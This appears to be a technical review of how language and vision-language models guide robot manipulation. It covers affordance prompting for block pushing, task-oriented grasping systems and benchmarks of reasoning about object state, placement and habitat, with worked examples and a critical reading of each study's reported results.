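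*Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* (2026) uses a smaller model, running on local hardware, to control a physical robot. According to the paper, the language models of 2022 were weak at programming and had no chance to debug their code, whereas current ones can write, run and correct a program. When the agent resumed its earlier session on a rearranged scene, it needed half as many tool calls.

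Constraints from VLMs are still in use, often with a learned controller to handle contact. *CoDex* (2026) uses a VLM to help work out where an object should go, then trains a policy in simulation to grasp and operate it. On a physical arm with a multi-fingered hand, it succeeded in 73% of attempts across six tasks, with five attempts at each. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot brought the object to the right pose and triggered its mechanism. As with VoxPoser's doors and windows, the VLM narrows down what to try, and the robot learns to handle contact through practice.

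Two other systems address gaps in ReKep. *RelAfford6D* (2026) handles hinged and sliding objects by locating both the part to move and the part that anchors it, so that the motion follows the joint. *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (2026) drops the VLM and learns the constraints from video of a person doing the task, such as turning a hammer and inserting it. This avoids constraints made up by a VLM, but someone has to demonstrate the task first.

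## Affordance prompting: the model scores object parts, then plans and moves

VoxPoser and ReKep left the arm's path to a planner or an optimizer. Cheng and colleagues removed that component too in LLM+A (the A stands for affordance). GPT-4 divides the task into steps and writes the coordinates that the arm moves to, with no training for the task. If the arm goes to the wrong side of a block, the cause is usually in GPT-4's output, because no learned skill or path search comes between that output and the arm's movement.

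The technique, affordance prompting, makes GPT-4 assign affordance values before it chooses a movement.

### From a list of parts to five waypoints

LLM+A works in a loop:

1. A detector finds the objects in the camera image and lists them as text, with their parts and positions.
2. A first prompt gives GPT-4 this list and the instruction. GPT-4 predicts the consequences of possible actions, gives each relevant part an affordance value and divides the task into subtasks.
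3. A second prompt asks GPT-4 to turn the current subtask and the affordance values into waypoints, which are coordinates for the end effector to pass through.
4. The robot moves through five waypoints. The detector then makes a new list and the loop starts again.

Only the planning half is zero-shot, because the prompt for the waypoints includes two worked examples.

The affordance values carry information from the first prompt to the second, where GPT-4 has to produce numbers. A subtask such as "push the purple block left" doesn't specify which side of the block to touch. A high affordance value on the right side gives GPT-4 a specific place to aim for.

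### Pushing the block left

Take the same purple block as before, 10 cm wide and centred at (50, 50), with the tip of the arm at (10, 50). The block's centre has to end up at x = 15. The first prompt should lead GPT-4 to something like the following, although the values here are invented:

| Side touched | Predicted consequence | Affordance value |
|---|---|---|
| Left | The block moves right, away from the goal | 0.0 |
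| Right | The block moves left, towards the goal | 0.9 |
| Near | The block moves away from the viewer | 0.1 |
| Far | The block moves towards the viewer | 0.1 |

Given the second prompt, the model then has to provide waypoints that reach the right side without touching the block's other sides. Five that would work are (10, 62), (62, 62), (62, 50), (45, 50) and (30, 50). The first three take the tip around the block, and the last two push the block. When the arm stops at x = 30, the block's right face is there too, so the block's centre is at x = 25. The detector reports the new position, and another 10 cm of pushing finishes the task.

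Without the table, a model can easily produce a plan that sounds right, such as "move to the block, then move left". Suppose it sends the tip to the block's centre at (50, 50) and then to (15, 50). The tip meets the left face at x = 45 and pushes it to x = 50, which moves the block's centre to x = 55. The tip then moves left, away from the block. Although the arm has followed its instructions exactly, the block is now 40 cm from the goal, when it started 35 cm away.

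Cheng and colleagues saw the comparison methods make this kind of mistake by touching the block on the wrong side. Of the six labels, "wrong part" fits this error. The models had probably learned the rule about pushing from the right, but their prompts didn't make them apply it before writing the coordinates.

### 59% on three pushing tasks

The pushing tests used Language-Table, a simulated table with an arm that moves in two dimensions. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023) describes a set-up with eight plastic blocks in four colours and six shapes, where the robot succeeds by bringing the block within a set distance of its target. LLM+A attempted 100 episodes of each of three tasks: pushing one block to another, pushing a block to a place on the table and separating blocks.

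| Method | How GPT-4 controls the arm | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| LLM+A | Predicts consequences, scores parts, then writes waypoints | 59% |
| Code as Policies | Writes a program | 32% |
| Plain prompt | Writes the movements without affordance prompting | 29% |
| ReAct | Alternates written reasoning with actions | 19% |

The plain prompt's average seems to be slightly wrong, though not by enough to matter. Its scores on the three tasks were 14%, 8% and 70%, which average 31%. GPT-4 already succeeded at one task 70% of the time with the plain prompt, so affordance prompting could have added at most 30 points there. LLM+A gained about 85 points in total across the three tasks, so at least 55 must have come from the other two.

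A 27-point gap over the next-best method is too large to be chance with 300 episodes per method. The comparison has a minor flaw because LLM+A used the June version of GPT-4 and the other methods used the July version. One month's changes to the model seem unlikely to account for a near doubling of success, but they could have had some effect.

Trained systems do considerably better on these tasks. In *From LLMs to Actions*, Shentu, Wu and colleagues (2024) connected a language model to a learned controller and trained them on Language-Table's recorded robot movements. Their system succeeded in 90% of attempts at pushing one block to another, 99% at separating blocks and 71% at pushing a block to a fixed location, an average of 87%. Language-Table has nearly 600,000 labelled recordings of an arm moving blocks, and LLM+A used none of them. The recordings are clearly worth having for a robot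 that will push blocks repeatedly, but LLM+A is more interesting for tasks that have no recordings.

Researchers have since given newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, direct control of robot arms, so the comparison between prompts is now more informative than the 59% figure.

### What went wrong in the other episodes

Cheng and colleagues sorted LLM+A's failures into five causes. These are the averages over the three pushing tasks, as shares of all episodes:

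| Cause | Share of episodes | Closest failure label |
|---|---|---|
| Affordance prediction | 13% | Wrong part |
| Motion control | 13% | Wrong motion or imprecise execution |
| Out of time | 10% | None; the time limit hides the original error |
| Object detection | 4% | Wrong location |
| Task planning | 4% | Depends on the faulty step |

The shares for each failure cause add up to 44% of episodes, although only 41% failed. The excess comes from the block-to-block task, where the causes total 68% but only 60% of episodes failed. The causes for the other two tasks match their failure rates. Some block-to-block episodes may have had two causes and been counted under both, or one of the numbers may be a misprint. Either way, the breakdown for that task is accurate only to within about eight percentage points.

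Even so, the table helps show what to fix. Planning caused few failures, so GPT-4 usually planned the right changes to the blocks. It more often erred in predicting which side to touch or in converting a good choice into coordinates. Correcting every wrong affordance prediction would have raised average success from 59% to 72%, assuming nothing else went wrong in those episodes. Perfect motion control would have brought the same gain.

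Timeouts are harder to interpret because they can start with an affordance error. For example, an arm may go to the wrong side, move the block the wrong way, and spend the rest of the episode correcting the mistake. Some of the 10% could therefore belong in the first two rows. Logging the earliest error in each episode would show how many do.

### Why one push after another is hardest

LLM+A succeeded in only 40% of block-to-block episodes, against an average of nearly 70% on the other two tasks. The trained system from Shentu and colleagues did better on block-to-block, 90% against 71%, so pushing one block to another isn't inherently harder than pushing it to a fixed location. The two studies may not have used identical settings, but the opposite results suggest that the difficulty has to do with how LLM+A produces its pushes.

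Separating two blocks can take a single push in almost any direction away from the other block, but pushing one block to another usually takes movement in two directions. Suppose the green block is to the left of the purple one and nearer the viewer. The arm can push the purple block's right side until the block is far enough left, but it then has to back away, travel around the block and push on the far side. GPT-4 has to predict the consequences and score the sides again, then write a new detour. In the earlier example, the detour used three of the five waypoints before the tip touched anything, so every change of side also uses up a good part of the time limit.

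Blocks also turn as they move. Wu, Wang and Tuytelaars (2026), in *Unifying Policy Learning and State Prediction through Spatial Language Modeling*, point out that the same pusher movement can slide and rotate a block by different amounts, depending on where the pusher makes contact and how the block is lying. If an off-centre push turns the purple block by 45 degrees, its rightmost point becomes a corner, about 7 cm from the centre, and a tip that presses on a corner easily slips off. The rule "push on the right to go left" is still true, but it is no longer precise enough for choosing where to place the tip.

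Errors then build up over a series of pushes, as they do over the six steps of a single push. Observing the scene again after every five waypoints helps, because the next plan starts from the block's actual position instead of the one GPT-4 predicted. But the time already spent is lost, and the next prediction can be wrong in the same way.

Even a model trained specifically on pushing accumulates errors when it predicts several steps ahead. Wu and colleagues gave their model a series of pusher movements and had it predict where a T-shaped block would go, using each prediction as the start of the next. The overlap between the predicted and simulated blocks, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area, fell from 0.96 in the first frame to 0.85 in the tenth.

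*Exploring Failure Cases in Multimodal Reasoning About Physical Dynamics* (Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy, 2024) describes a related problem. In a simple simulated environment, language models sometimes got individual facts about objects right but failed to combine them when they had to move and place the objects. Similarly, GPT-4 could probably state the fact behind each push in the block-to-block task, but using four or five of these facts in order, each with new coordinates, is harder.

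### Consequence prediction or affordance values?

LLM+A prompts GPT-4 both to predict consequences and to score object parts, and the plain-prompt comparison removed both steps. The rise from 29% to 59% could therefore have come from either step, from both, or only from GPT-4 writing more before it answered. Nobody seems to have rerun LLM+A with just one step removed, but other experiments help narrow down the explanation.

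Extra reasoning alone probably doesn't explain LLM+A's gains. ReAct, which also had GPT-4 write out its reasoning, did worse than the plain prompt. In a test without a robot, *Reasoning about Affordances* (2025) found that step-by-step prompting raised models' scores on affordance questions by 5.35% on average. It helped in five of six comparisons, but the improvement was statistically significant in only three. These gains are far smaller than LLM+A's, though answering questions about objects is a different task from steering an arm.

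Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested affordances more directly in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*. They had a language model help a simulated robot move blocks close together. The robot had ready-made skills for picking up and placing blocks, and a search program had to find a good sequence of these skills. In one version, the language model predicted the consequences of any action the search tried. In another, it first listed the actions possible in the current state, and the search considered only those.

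With three blocks, consequence prediction alone never found a solution within the search limit, and the robot never finished the task within ten steps. With the list of possible actions, the robot finished in five steps on average, and in two when a program supplied a correct list. The list also helped with five and seven blocks. With seven, the average reward in the simulator rose from −0.84 to 0.21, which is still poor.

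Limiting the options helps because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of steps. With 12 possible actions at each step, there are 12⁴ = 20,736 different four-step plans. If only three actions are worth considering, there are 3⁴ = 81. But the list may leave out an action the task needs, and then the search can't find a plan that works. In a separate test, Khetarpal and colleagues replaced the language model's predictions with a perfect simulator, and the search still failed when the affordances were wrong. They propose keeping a small chance of trying actions that the list excludes.

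This suggests that the affordance values accounted for much of LLM+A's performance, but the DeepMind experiment is only loosely comparable. There, an affordance is an action that will succeed, such as picking up a block with nothing on top of it, and the prompt gave the language model rules of this kind in plain English. LLM+A's values concern which side to touch for a particular goal. The DeepMind search was also limited to four simulations per decision, so consequence prediction might have done better with more computation, and each experiment was run only four times.

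Wu and colleagues trained a small model from scratch, using 40 human demonstrations, to push a T-shaped block onto a target with a physical robot arm. A version that learned only the demonstrated actions succeeded in one of 20 attempts. When the model also had to predict how the block would move, it succeeded in 13. Adding practice at predicting the results of random pushes raised this to 16. Learning to predict the results of actions helped considerably, although 20 attempts per version is a small sample.

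While controlling the arm, the trained model output only the pusher's next positions, without writing out any predictions. Whatever it had learned about the consequences of pushing was already in its parameters. GPT-4 had no such training with blocks, so its predictions relied on what it had learned from text. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a pushing robot needs to know what its pushes do, but weaker evidence that asking a language model for predictions is enough to supply that knowledge.

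### Picking things up, and leaving the simulator

LLM+A did much better at picking up and placing objects. Its success rates on five such tasks ranged from 76% to 96%, again over 100 simulated episodes each. A firmly held object moves with the arm, so the model doesn't have to choose a new side of the object for every change of direction, and a small error in the path no longer turns it.

Cheng and colleagues didn't test any other methods on these five tasks, so we can't tell from the scores whether affordance prompting helped. A simpler prompt might also have done well. Kwon, Di Palo and Johns (2023) found in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Trajectory Generators* that Code as Policies, with its usual worked examples and ready-made movements, was nearly perfect at basic pick-and-place in simulation.

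LLM+A was tested only in simulation. In the closest experiment on a physical robot, Kwon and colleagues gave GPT-4 control of an arm with a two-fingered gripper. GPT-4 could call an object detector but had to produce every gripper position itself, with no worked examples in the prompt. It made five attempts at each of 30 tasks, such as opening a bottle cap, wiping a plate and pushing a can to the right.

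This prompt asked GPT-4 to describe which part of the object the robot should interact with, such as the handle of a pan. When the researchers removed that instruction, success fell on a sample of five tasks. This is probably the cleanest evidence that naming the part helps a real robot, because the rest of the prompt stayed the same, unlike in the LLM+A comparison. Removing the instructions to plan step by step hurt performance more, and GPT-4 then left out necessary actions such as opening the gripper.

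GPT-4 could write the positions as plain numbers or as a program that calculated them. The choice made little difference for most tasks. For tasks with complicated shapes, such as drawing a circle or a star, GPT-4 succeeded 60% of the time with a program and 10% with plain numbers. Plain numbers should be good enough for LLM+A's short, straight pushes.

In simulation, with exact object positions, the prompt from Kwon and colleagues succeeded in 57.3% of attempts at the 30 tasks, compared with 22.0% for Code as Policies. On the physical robot, an inaccurate gripper position or angle caused 48.3% of failures, the largest share, and faulty planning caused 25.9%. In LLM+A's simulated pushing, motion control made up only about 30% of the recorded causes of failure. The tasks and categories differ, but a real gripper, which has to close around objects of many shapes, is very likely harder to position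 than a rod beside a block.

The bowl was an example of "wrong part". In every trial, GPT-4 first tried to grasp it at its centre, where there is only empty space above the bottom, and failed. After each attempt, the system gave GPT-4 the bowl's recorded positions so that it could work out that the bowl hadn't moved and write a new plan. In one of the five trials, it moved the gripper to the rim on its third attempt and lifted the bowl, raising the success rate from 0% to 20%.

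Even if the model had chosen the rim, the detector might not have outlined it correctly. Most of the detection errors in these tests were failures to outline a part that GPT-4 had specified, such as the rim of a bowl or the slot of a toaster. LLM+A mostly avoided this problem because it was tested on simple blocks in a simulator, where detection errors caused only 4% of episodes to fail.

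## Task-oriented grasping: naming the part to hold and finding it in the image

Task-oriented grasping means choosing where to hold an object according to what the robot will do with it next. A robot about to cut with a knife should hold the handle, but one about to pass the knife to someone may do better to hold the blade side and leave the handle free. A program that looks only for a firm grip can choose the wrong part. Giuili, Atari and Sintov (2025), in *ORACLE-Grasp*, give the example of holding a drill by its bit, which may be secure but makes drilling impossible.

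Language models have learned many of these conventions, but a robot also has to find the part in the image. Some researchers have tried to solve this by combining existing general models, and others by training new ones on images of parts.

### From a list of parts to a grasp

Tong, Balaji and colleagues (2025), in *OVAL-Grasp*, combined existing models and trained nothing. Their system works in five steps:

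1. GPT-4o takes the task, identifies the object and lists the parts to hold and the parts to avoid.
2. PartGLEE, a vision model that finds parts by name, outlines each one in the camera image and gives a confidence score.
3. The system builds a heatmap over the image. Every pixel on the object gets a positive value. The system then adds the confidence score on parts to hold and subtracts it on parts to avoid.
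4. A separate program, ContactGraspNet, proposes grasps all over the object, without regard to the task.
5. The system scores each proposed grasp on the heatmap, and the robot carries out the best one.

The score adds the heatmap value at the point where the gripper would touch the object to the value at the point on the object closest to the gripper's line of approach. The second value penalises a grasp that touches the right part but gets in the way of another part.

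Suppose, using invented numbers, that every pixel on a knife starts with a score of 0.5, and PartGLEE outlines the handle with a confidence of 0.9 and the blade with 0.8. For cutting, the handle scores 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 and the blade scores 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. For handing over the knife, GPT-4o swaps the lists of parts to hold and parts to avoid, so the handle scores −0.4 and the blade scores 1.3.

| Proposed grasp | Score for cutting | Score for handing over |
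|---|---|---|
| Touches the handle, approach line meets the handle | 2.8 | −0.8 |
| Touches the handle, approach line meets the blade | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Touches the blade, approach line meets the blade | −0.6 | 2.6 |

The proposed grasps are the same for both tasks, and only their ranking changes. GPT-4o does not have to output coordinates. CoPa, the 2024 system that wrote constraints on whole parts, chose grasps similarly, by outlining the part to hold and discarding grasps outside it.

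### Right part, failed grasp

Tong and colleagues tested OVAL-Grasp on a Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm and a two-fingered gripper. They used 20 household objects with three tasks each, every task calling for a different part. They compared it with GraspGPT, which uses a language model's descriptions to help a trained network score grasps, and ShapeGrasp, which divides an object into simple shapes and has a language model choose one. Unlike OVAL-Grasp, both of these methods received a perfect outline of the object.

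| Method | Correct part outlined | Object lifted by that part | Lifts per correct part |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraspGPT | 60.0% | 56.7% | 94% |
| ShapeGrasp | 73.3% | 66.7% | 91% |
| OVAL-Grasp | 95.0% | 78.3% | 82% |

The last column is the lift rate divided by the part rate. OVAL-Grasp was the best at finding parts but the worst at lifting objects by the parts it had found. This may be because it attempted harder parts. ShapeGrasp, for example, failed to find the lid of a pitcher and the pull tab of a can, so it never had to grip them.

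In 60 trials, these rates mean that OVAL-Grasp failed to outline the right part three times and failed ten more times after outlining it. The first three failures happened because GPT-4o listed the wrong parts or PartGLEE produced no usable outline. In the other ten, ContactGraspNet proposed only marginal grasps or none. Some of those ten probably belong under "unfit for the object's state or the robot's body", because a part can be right for the task but too thin or flat for the gripper. The paper attributes most failures to GPT-4o's list of parts, but given these numbers, that can only be true of the first three.

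A trial counted as a success once the robot lifted the object by the right part. The robot didn't have to pour from the pitcher or open the can, so 78.3% is an upper limit on how often these grasps would have led to a finished task.

The system depends on both its language model and its vision model. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-3.5 Turbo reduced correct part selection from 95.0% to 58.3%, partly because the older model tended to describe whole objects instead of parts. With a small version of DeepSeek-R1, it fell to 33.3%. With GPT-4o but an older vision model, VLPart, it was 78.3%. By late 2025, then, a good general language model was rarely the weak point on tidy tables.

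In 15 cluttered scenes with overlapping and partly hidden objects, OVAL-Grasp found the right part in 80.0%, ShapeGrasp in 46.7% and GraspGPT in 26.7%, although neither of the other methods was designed for clutter. Most of OVAL-Grasp's errors now came from PartGLEE, which could outline the handles of several overlapping objects even when given the right part name. Better commonsense would not fix that location error. The robot didn't attempt any grasps in these scenes, so the drop in actual lifts could be larger.

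Because OVAL-Grasp worked from the image, it could handle parts that have no distinct shape. When asked to leave a barcode or a soup label visible, it rejected grasps that would have covered them. But the system was open loop and took about 20 seconds to choose each grasp.

### One model choosing squares on a grid

ORACLE-Grasp uses a single model, the 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2-Vision, both to choose the part to hold and to find it in the image. Such models are poor at giving exact positions, so Giuili and colleagues turned the problem into a multiple-choice question.

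The system first prompts the model to describe the main object and the parts someone could hold. It then divides the image into a grid and prompts the model to choose the best square to grasp, with a brief explanation. It repeats this step up to six times, using grids of three to nine squares a side. If the first three answers fall close together, the system zooms in and prompts the model three more times. The grasp point is the average of the chosen squares' centres, with extra weight for squares that overlap strongly. The direction in which the centres spread out determines the gripper's angle.

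The grid made a large difference on 100 test images. When the researchers asked the model to draw a box around the place to grasp, the centre of the box was, on average, 61% of the object's size away from the nearest grasp a person had marked. With the grid and both prompts, this error was 5.1%. The paper describes the objects in these images as new to the model, but that seems unlikely because they include mugs, saws and frying pans in photographs from the web.

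On a physical Franka arm, ORACLE-Grasp succeeded in 88 of 100 grasp attempts across 20 objects. The chosen point sometimes fell in empty space, such as the gap inside a kettle's handle, and the system used depth readings to move it to the nearest solid surface along the camera's line of sight. This correction cut the average distance from the human-marked grasp from 20.9 to 10.3 millimetres. The briefcase had the lowest success rate, 60%, probably because its handle is small compared with the rest of it.

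The 88% came from an easier test than OVAL-Grasp's 78.3%. There was only one object in view, the robot had no task to prepare for, and any successful pick-up counted, whichever part the gripper held. Under that last criterion, the USB cable was a success every time because a cable can be held almost anywhere. Its grasp point was 25 millimetres from the one a person had marked, the largest error of all 20 objects. Requiring the robot to hold each object in three different places, as the Fetch did, would be a much better test of whether the model understood the parts.

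### Training on a quarter of a million images

In *RAGNet*, Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) collected 273,000 images of 180 kinds of object, with the region to grasp marked in each. For a wok, that region is the handle, and for a drinks can it is the whole can. They used the images to train AffordanceNet, which outlines the region and passes it to a grasp generator.

The usual score for an outline is its overlap with the correct one, the area the two share divided by the area they cover together. The average overlaps below are percentages. LISA and GLaMM are general models that outline whatever a prompt describes, and neither was trained on RAGNet.

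| Test images | AffordanceNet | LISA | GLaMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand tools and utensils, familiar types | 60.3 | 16.2 | 24.9 |
| Tabletop objects, familiar types | 63.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 |
| Tabletop objects, new types | 45.6 | 25.2 | 19.2 |
| Images from a new source | 37.4 | 21.5 | 19.7 |

Training more than doubled the overlap on familiar types of object, but less of the gain carried over to new types. The wording of the prompts somewhat inflates even the gain on familiar types. LISA and GLaMM were prompted to find an object's "affordance map", a phrase that may not have been in their training data. Vision models without a language model received plainer prompts, such as "hammer handle", and scored between 34.7 and 40.9 on the tools. AffordanceNet led those models by about 20 points.

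The result for new types of tabletop object also depended on training images from the same source as the test images. The researchers added their datasets one at a time. After the first three, which showed tools, robots at work and household scenes, the score on new tabletop objects had fallen from 25.2 to 8.0, well below the untrained model's score. It rose to 51.5 only when they added tabletop images from the same collection as the test. So AffordanceNet could cope with a new object on a familiar kind of table, but training on a large set of images from elsewhere had not been enough to achieve this.

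On a UR5 arm in a room that was not in the training data, AffordanceNet succeeded in 70% of 100 grasp attempts across ten objects. GraspNet, a grasp generator with no information about parts, succeeded in 32%. Because GraspNet can't follow instructions, the researchers left only the target object on the table. The comparison therefore tested how well the systems chose where to hold an object, not whether they could pick it out from others.

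Wu and colleagues ran a more informative test with five of the objects, in which they changed only the model that outlined the region. These are the successes out of ten:

| Outline from | Can | Pen | Screwdriver | Hammer | Wok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA | 8 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| VLPart | 7 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| AffordanceNet | 8 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

LISA did as well as AffordanceNet with the can, which a gripper can hold anywhere. With the three objects with handles, LISA succeeded in 1 of 30 attempts and AffordanceNet in 21. Training on parts clearly helped a physical arm here, at least compared with a general model from 2024.

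The wording of the instruction mattered more on the robot than in the images. Overlap on tool images was 58.2 when the instruction described a use without naming the object, such as asking for something to drive nails into wood, and 58.3 when a similar request included the name. On the robot arm, success was 70% with the standard instruction, 62% with a conversational request that named the object and 48% with one that didn't. Each success rate comes from 50 attempts, so the drop from 70% to 48% is probably real, and the image results did not predict it.

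### Choosing the object before the part

When an instruction doesn't name the object to use, the robot must choose one before deciding which part to hold. In *Afford-X*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to choose whole objects for a task. Given "clean bottle with something", it should outline a napkin, not the bottle, even though the bottle is the only object mentioned.

GPT-4 produced the training labels for Afford-X. It wrote tasks for each kind of object, matched and ranked the objects that suited each task, and then checked the pairs for mistakes. Afford-X therefore learned GPT-4's commonsense from labeled images, and it is small enough to run on a robot's own computer. It processed 2.38 images a second, compared with 0.04 for GPT-4V with a separate detector.

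The model needed varied training tasks to handle new ones. Performance was measured by average precision, a score out of 100 that is higher when the model outlines the right objects and ranks them above the wrong ones. A version trained on 14 tasks scored 45.3 on those tasks but 1.6 on 80 new ones. Training on nearly 1,500 tasks raised the score on new tasks to 26.3. In a further test with new tasks, the version trained on nearly 1,500 tasks scored 37.2 on common kinds of object and only 8.3 on rarer kinds.

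Zhu and colleagues tested Afford-X with a robot only in simulation. Over 150 trials, it chose a suitable object 86% of the time, and the robot grasped it in 45% of trials. With GPT-4o naming the object and a general detector finding it, the figures were 17% and 6%. Poor judgement by GPT-4o or errors by the detector could equally explain the 17%. In an earlier test on simulated scenes, GPT-4V with the same detector scored 50.6 in average precision against 67.3 for Afford-X, a much smaller gap than in the robot trials.

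The grasping figure is low, considering that the simulator prevented slips by attaching the object to the gripper whenever the gripper closed near enough. The robot still failed in almost half of the trials in which Afford-X had chosen the right object, often with thin, flat objects such as spoons and forks. Afford-X outlines the whole spoon and leaves the choice of part to the grasp planner, so the planner had no guidance about the handle.

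### When several parts are right

Most tests of part-finding allow only one correct answer, even though an image may show several valid parts, such as the handles of four mugs on a table. In *Affordance2Action*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) built a test around such scenes. In one set of 5,000 images, 77.2% had at least two valid regions. They also added small trainable components to SAM3, a general segmentation model released in 2025, and trained the resulting model to outline these regions. It processes about ten images a second.

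In their tests, training LISA on the new data raised its average overlap from 25.8 to 68.3 on images of single objects and from 33.3 to 53.2 in scenes with several objects.

Newer general models leave less room for improvement. When the prompt named the part, SAM3 alone scored 60.8 in the scenes with several objects, and the trained version scored 63.4. The trained version found more of the valid parts, but a larger share of its proposals were wrong. When the instruction gave only the task, as in "open the microwave oven", the trained version's overlap was 55.4 on a separate set of images. This was probably lower partly because the model had to work out which part to use, though the images also differed.

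Liu and colleagues then checked whether better outlines helped a physical arm. They trained controllers on 100 human demonstrations of each of four tasks. One saw the plain camera image, while another saw the same image with the relevant part highlighted. A third had its highlighting from UAD, an older method that produces a blurrier heatmap. These are the successes out of ten, except for the totals:

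| Task | Plain image | Part highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 8 | 9 |
| Stack objects | 6 | 8 |
| Place a cup | 6 | 7 |
| Place a phone | 2 | 2 |
| Total out of 40 | 22 | 26 |

Four extra successes in 40 could easily be chance, although success also rose in a larger simulated test, from 87.8% to 94.4%. The controller with UAD's heatmaps succeeded only 16 times on the physical arm, fewer than the one with no highlighting, and it also did worse in simulation. Evidently, a highlight in the wrong place can make a controller perform worse than it would with none. For the phone, highlighting the right part made no difference, and the paper cites contact, alignment and movement as difficulties that an outline cannot resolve.

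### Models trained to point

Google DeepMind trains a general-purpose line of models for this kind of work, Gemini Robotics-ER (short for "embodied reasoning"). The model can return a point in the image instead of an outline. In *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, Graesser and Xu (2026) give identifying the best grasp points as one use of pointing, along with counting, tracing a path and picking out objects that fit a condition, such as being small enough to go inside a cup.

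The main example for ER 1.6 is a picture of tools. The model pointed correctly to two hammers, a pair of scissors, a paintbrush and six pairs of pliers, and did not point to a wheelbarrow, which wasn't in the picture. The previous version, ER 1.5, missed the scissors and pointed to a wheelbarrow. Gemini 3.0 Flash, a general model without the robotics specialisation, came close to ER 1.6 but was less accurate on the pliers. In this example, special training gave only a small advantage over a good general model. The example is also limited to one picture and tests whether models can find whole tools, not their handles.

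The latest model in the line is Gemini Robotics ER 2, from July 2026. Gemini Robotics 2.5, introduced in November (Parada, 2026), is a VLA. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes how ER 2 plans the task, follows its progress on video and hands the movement to a separate VLA. Its three spatial benchmarks cover detecting success, reading instruments and answering questions about images, but none tests pointing at parts.

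Neither ER announcement reports how often an arm guided by the model's points grasps the right part. A point also gives less information than a grasp requires. It can mark the middle of a knife's handle, but the controller still has to work out how to angle the gripper, how wide to open it and whether the fingers will fit between the handle and the table.

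## Object state, placement and robot body: judgements that depend on circumstances

A robot may fail even when the model correctly points to a mug's handle. A mug holds water only if it is unbroken and upright, and a robot can pick it up only if its gripper opens wide enough. Errors from ignoring these conditions are labelled "unfit for the object's state or the robot's body", as are most of the precondition errors in CAPE.

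Three tests from 2023 and 2024 measured how well models handle these conditions. No scores for 2026 models appear to have been published on any of them, so the results describe only older models. The kinds of mistake they found still matter, because newer work on cameras and unusual robots has found some of the same ones.

### A clean knife, a broken knife and a pair of scissors

Suppose someone wants to cut a cake, and the kitchen has a clean knife, a broken knife, a pair of scissors and a pillow. The pillow can't cut anything. The scissors can cut, but few people would use them on a cake. The broken knife is the right tool in the wrong state. *Physical Reasoning and Object Planning for Household Embodied Agents* (Agrawal, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) separately tests these three reasons for rejecting an object, using a multiple-choice test called COAT that covers 75 household tasks and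 100 objects.

All the questions are in text. One about context asks whether a toaster or a stove burner is better for reheating coffee. In the questions about physical state, a short list describes each option's material, weight, temperature, condition and whether it is in use. These are the percentages of correct answers with five options, where guessing would score 20%:

| What the question tests | PaLM | GPT-3.5 |
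|---|---|---|
| General use | 92.7 | 92.1 |
| Context | 65.0 | 66.9 |
| State, with one option ready to use | 74.6 to 85.9 | 64.5 to 74.0 |
| State, with five flawed but usable options | 32.4 | 28.3 |

Both models correctly identified what household objects are for. GPT-3.5 had an advantage on the first row because the researchers had used it to help list which objects suit which uses, but PaLM did just as well without that advantage.

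Some questions in the bottom row have no obvious answer, so the row may be less alarming than it looks. In one, the options for reheating coffee include a clean microwave that is in use and a dirty stove burner that is free. The answer key gives the burner because annotators ranked the options by how soon the agent could start. Many people would rather wait for the microwave, and the question doesn't include the length of the wait.

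The models' errors are harder to excuse on questions that offered one usable object and four that were unusable, for example because they were broken. PaLM chose an unusable object 35.9% of the time and GPT-3.5 38.4%. Guessing would have produced 80%, so both models took the descriptions into account. But a robot that chose unusable objects this often, when a usable one was available, would not be much help in a kitchen.

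The smaller models in the study tended to choose the object people most often use for a task, even when the object's description showed that it wasn't ready to use.

### Table salt as something to sit on

The right answer can also depend on what a word refers to. People can eat or roll an apple from a tree, but not an apple logo. For *TEXT2AFFORD*, Adak, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) collected 2,368 mentions of objects in ordinary sentences and had annotators judge each against 15 actions, such as lifting, throwing, sitting on and pouring from, for a total of 35,520 combinations of sentence, object and action.

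GPT-3.5 scored 0.41 with no examples and 0.44 with five, against 0.18 for a random baseline. Three people new to the task got about 88% of a sample right. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the scoring rule for models was strict. The 88% seems to be a plain share of correct answers, whereas a model got credit for a correct action only if it scored that action above every incorrect one for the same object. GPT-3.5 answered yes or no, so one mistaken yes could cancel all its correct ones. For example, if an apple affords four of the 15 actions and a model gets 14 of the 15 answers right but makes one mistaken yes, it scores zero for the apple.

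Some errors came from associations between words. For "table salt", a small language model ranked sitting as the most likely action, apparently because of the word "table". For "the window sill", the top answers were looking through it and watching it.

The annotators often disagreed about whether someone can throw a cat or lift a table. The question "can a human lift this?" doesn't specify which human, and a strong adult can lift many tables that a child can't. This fits Gibson's point that an affordance depends on the observer's body. The question about the cat may be as much about whether throwing it is acceptable as about whether it is possible. GPT-3.5 also made more mistakes on the objects that people disagreed about.

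### Upside-down jars and flipped chairs

A pushed glass slides if it is standing on its base and rolls if it is lying on its side. Linguists use "habitat" to mean the arrangement an object must be in for an action to work. *Large Language Models Are Challenged by Habitat-Centered Reasoning* (Ghaffari and Krishnaswamy, 2024) compares questions about habitats with questions about affordances in general.

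One affordance question is whether a cardboard box or a solid block can contain something. One habitat question is which way a chair's legs point after it has been flipped over. The test has 94 affordance questions and 116 habitat questions, all with photographs or generated images for models that accept them. Two people answered every question and gave the same answers.

The researchers tested 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best score on affordances was 77%, from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, while guessing would score 32%. The best score on habitats was 57%, while guessing would score 48% because most of those questions had fewer options.

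Even that nine-point lead is weak evidence of understanding. On 116 questions, a model that guessed would typically score within about five points of 48%, and the best of 16 guessing models would score around 56%. The results are therefore roughly what we would expect if every model were guessing on the habitat questions.

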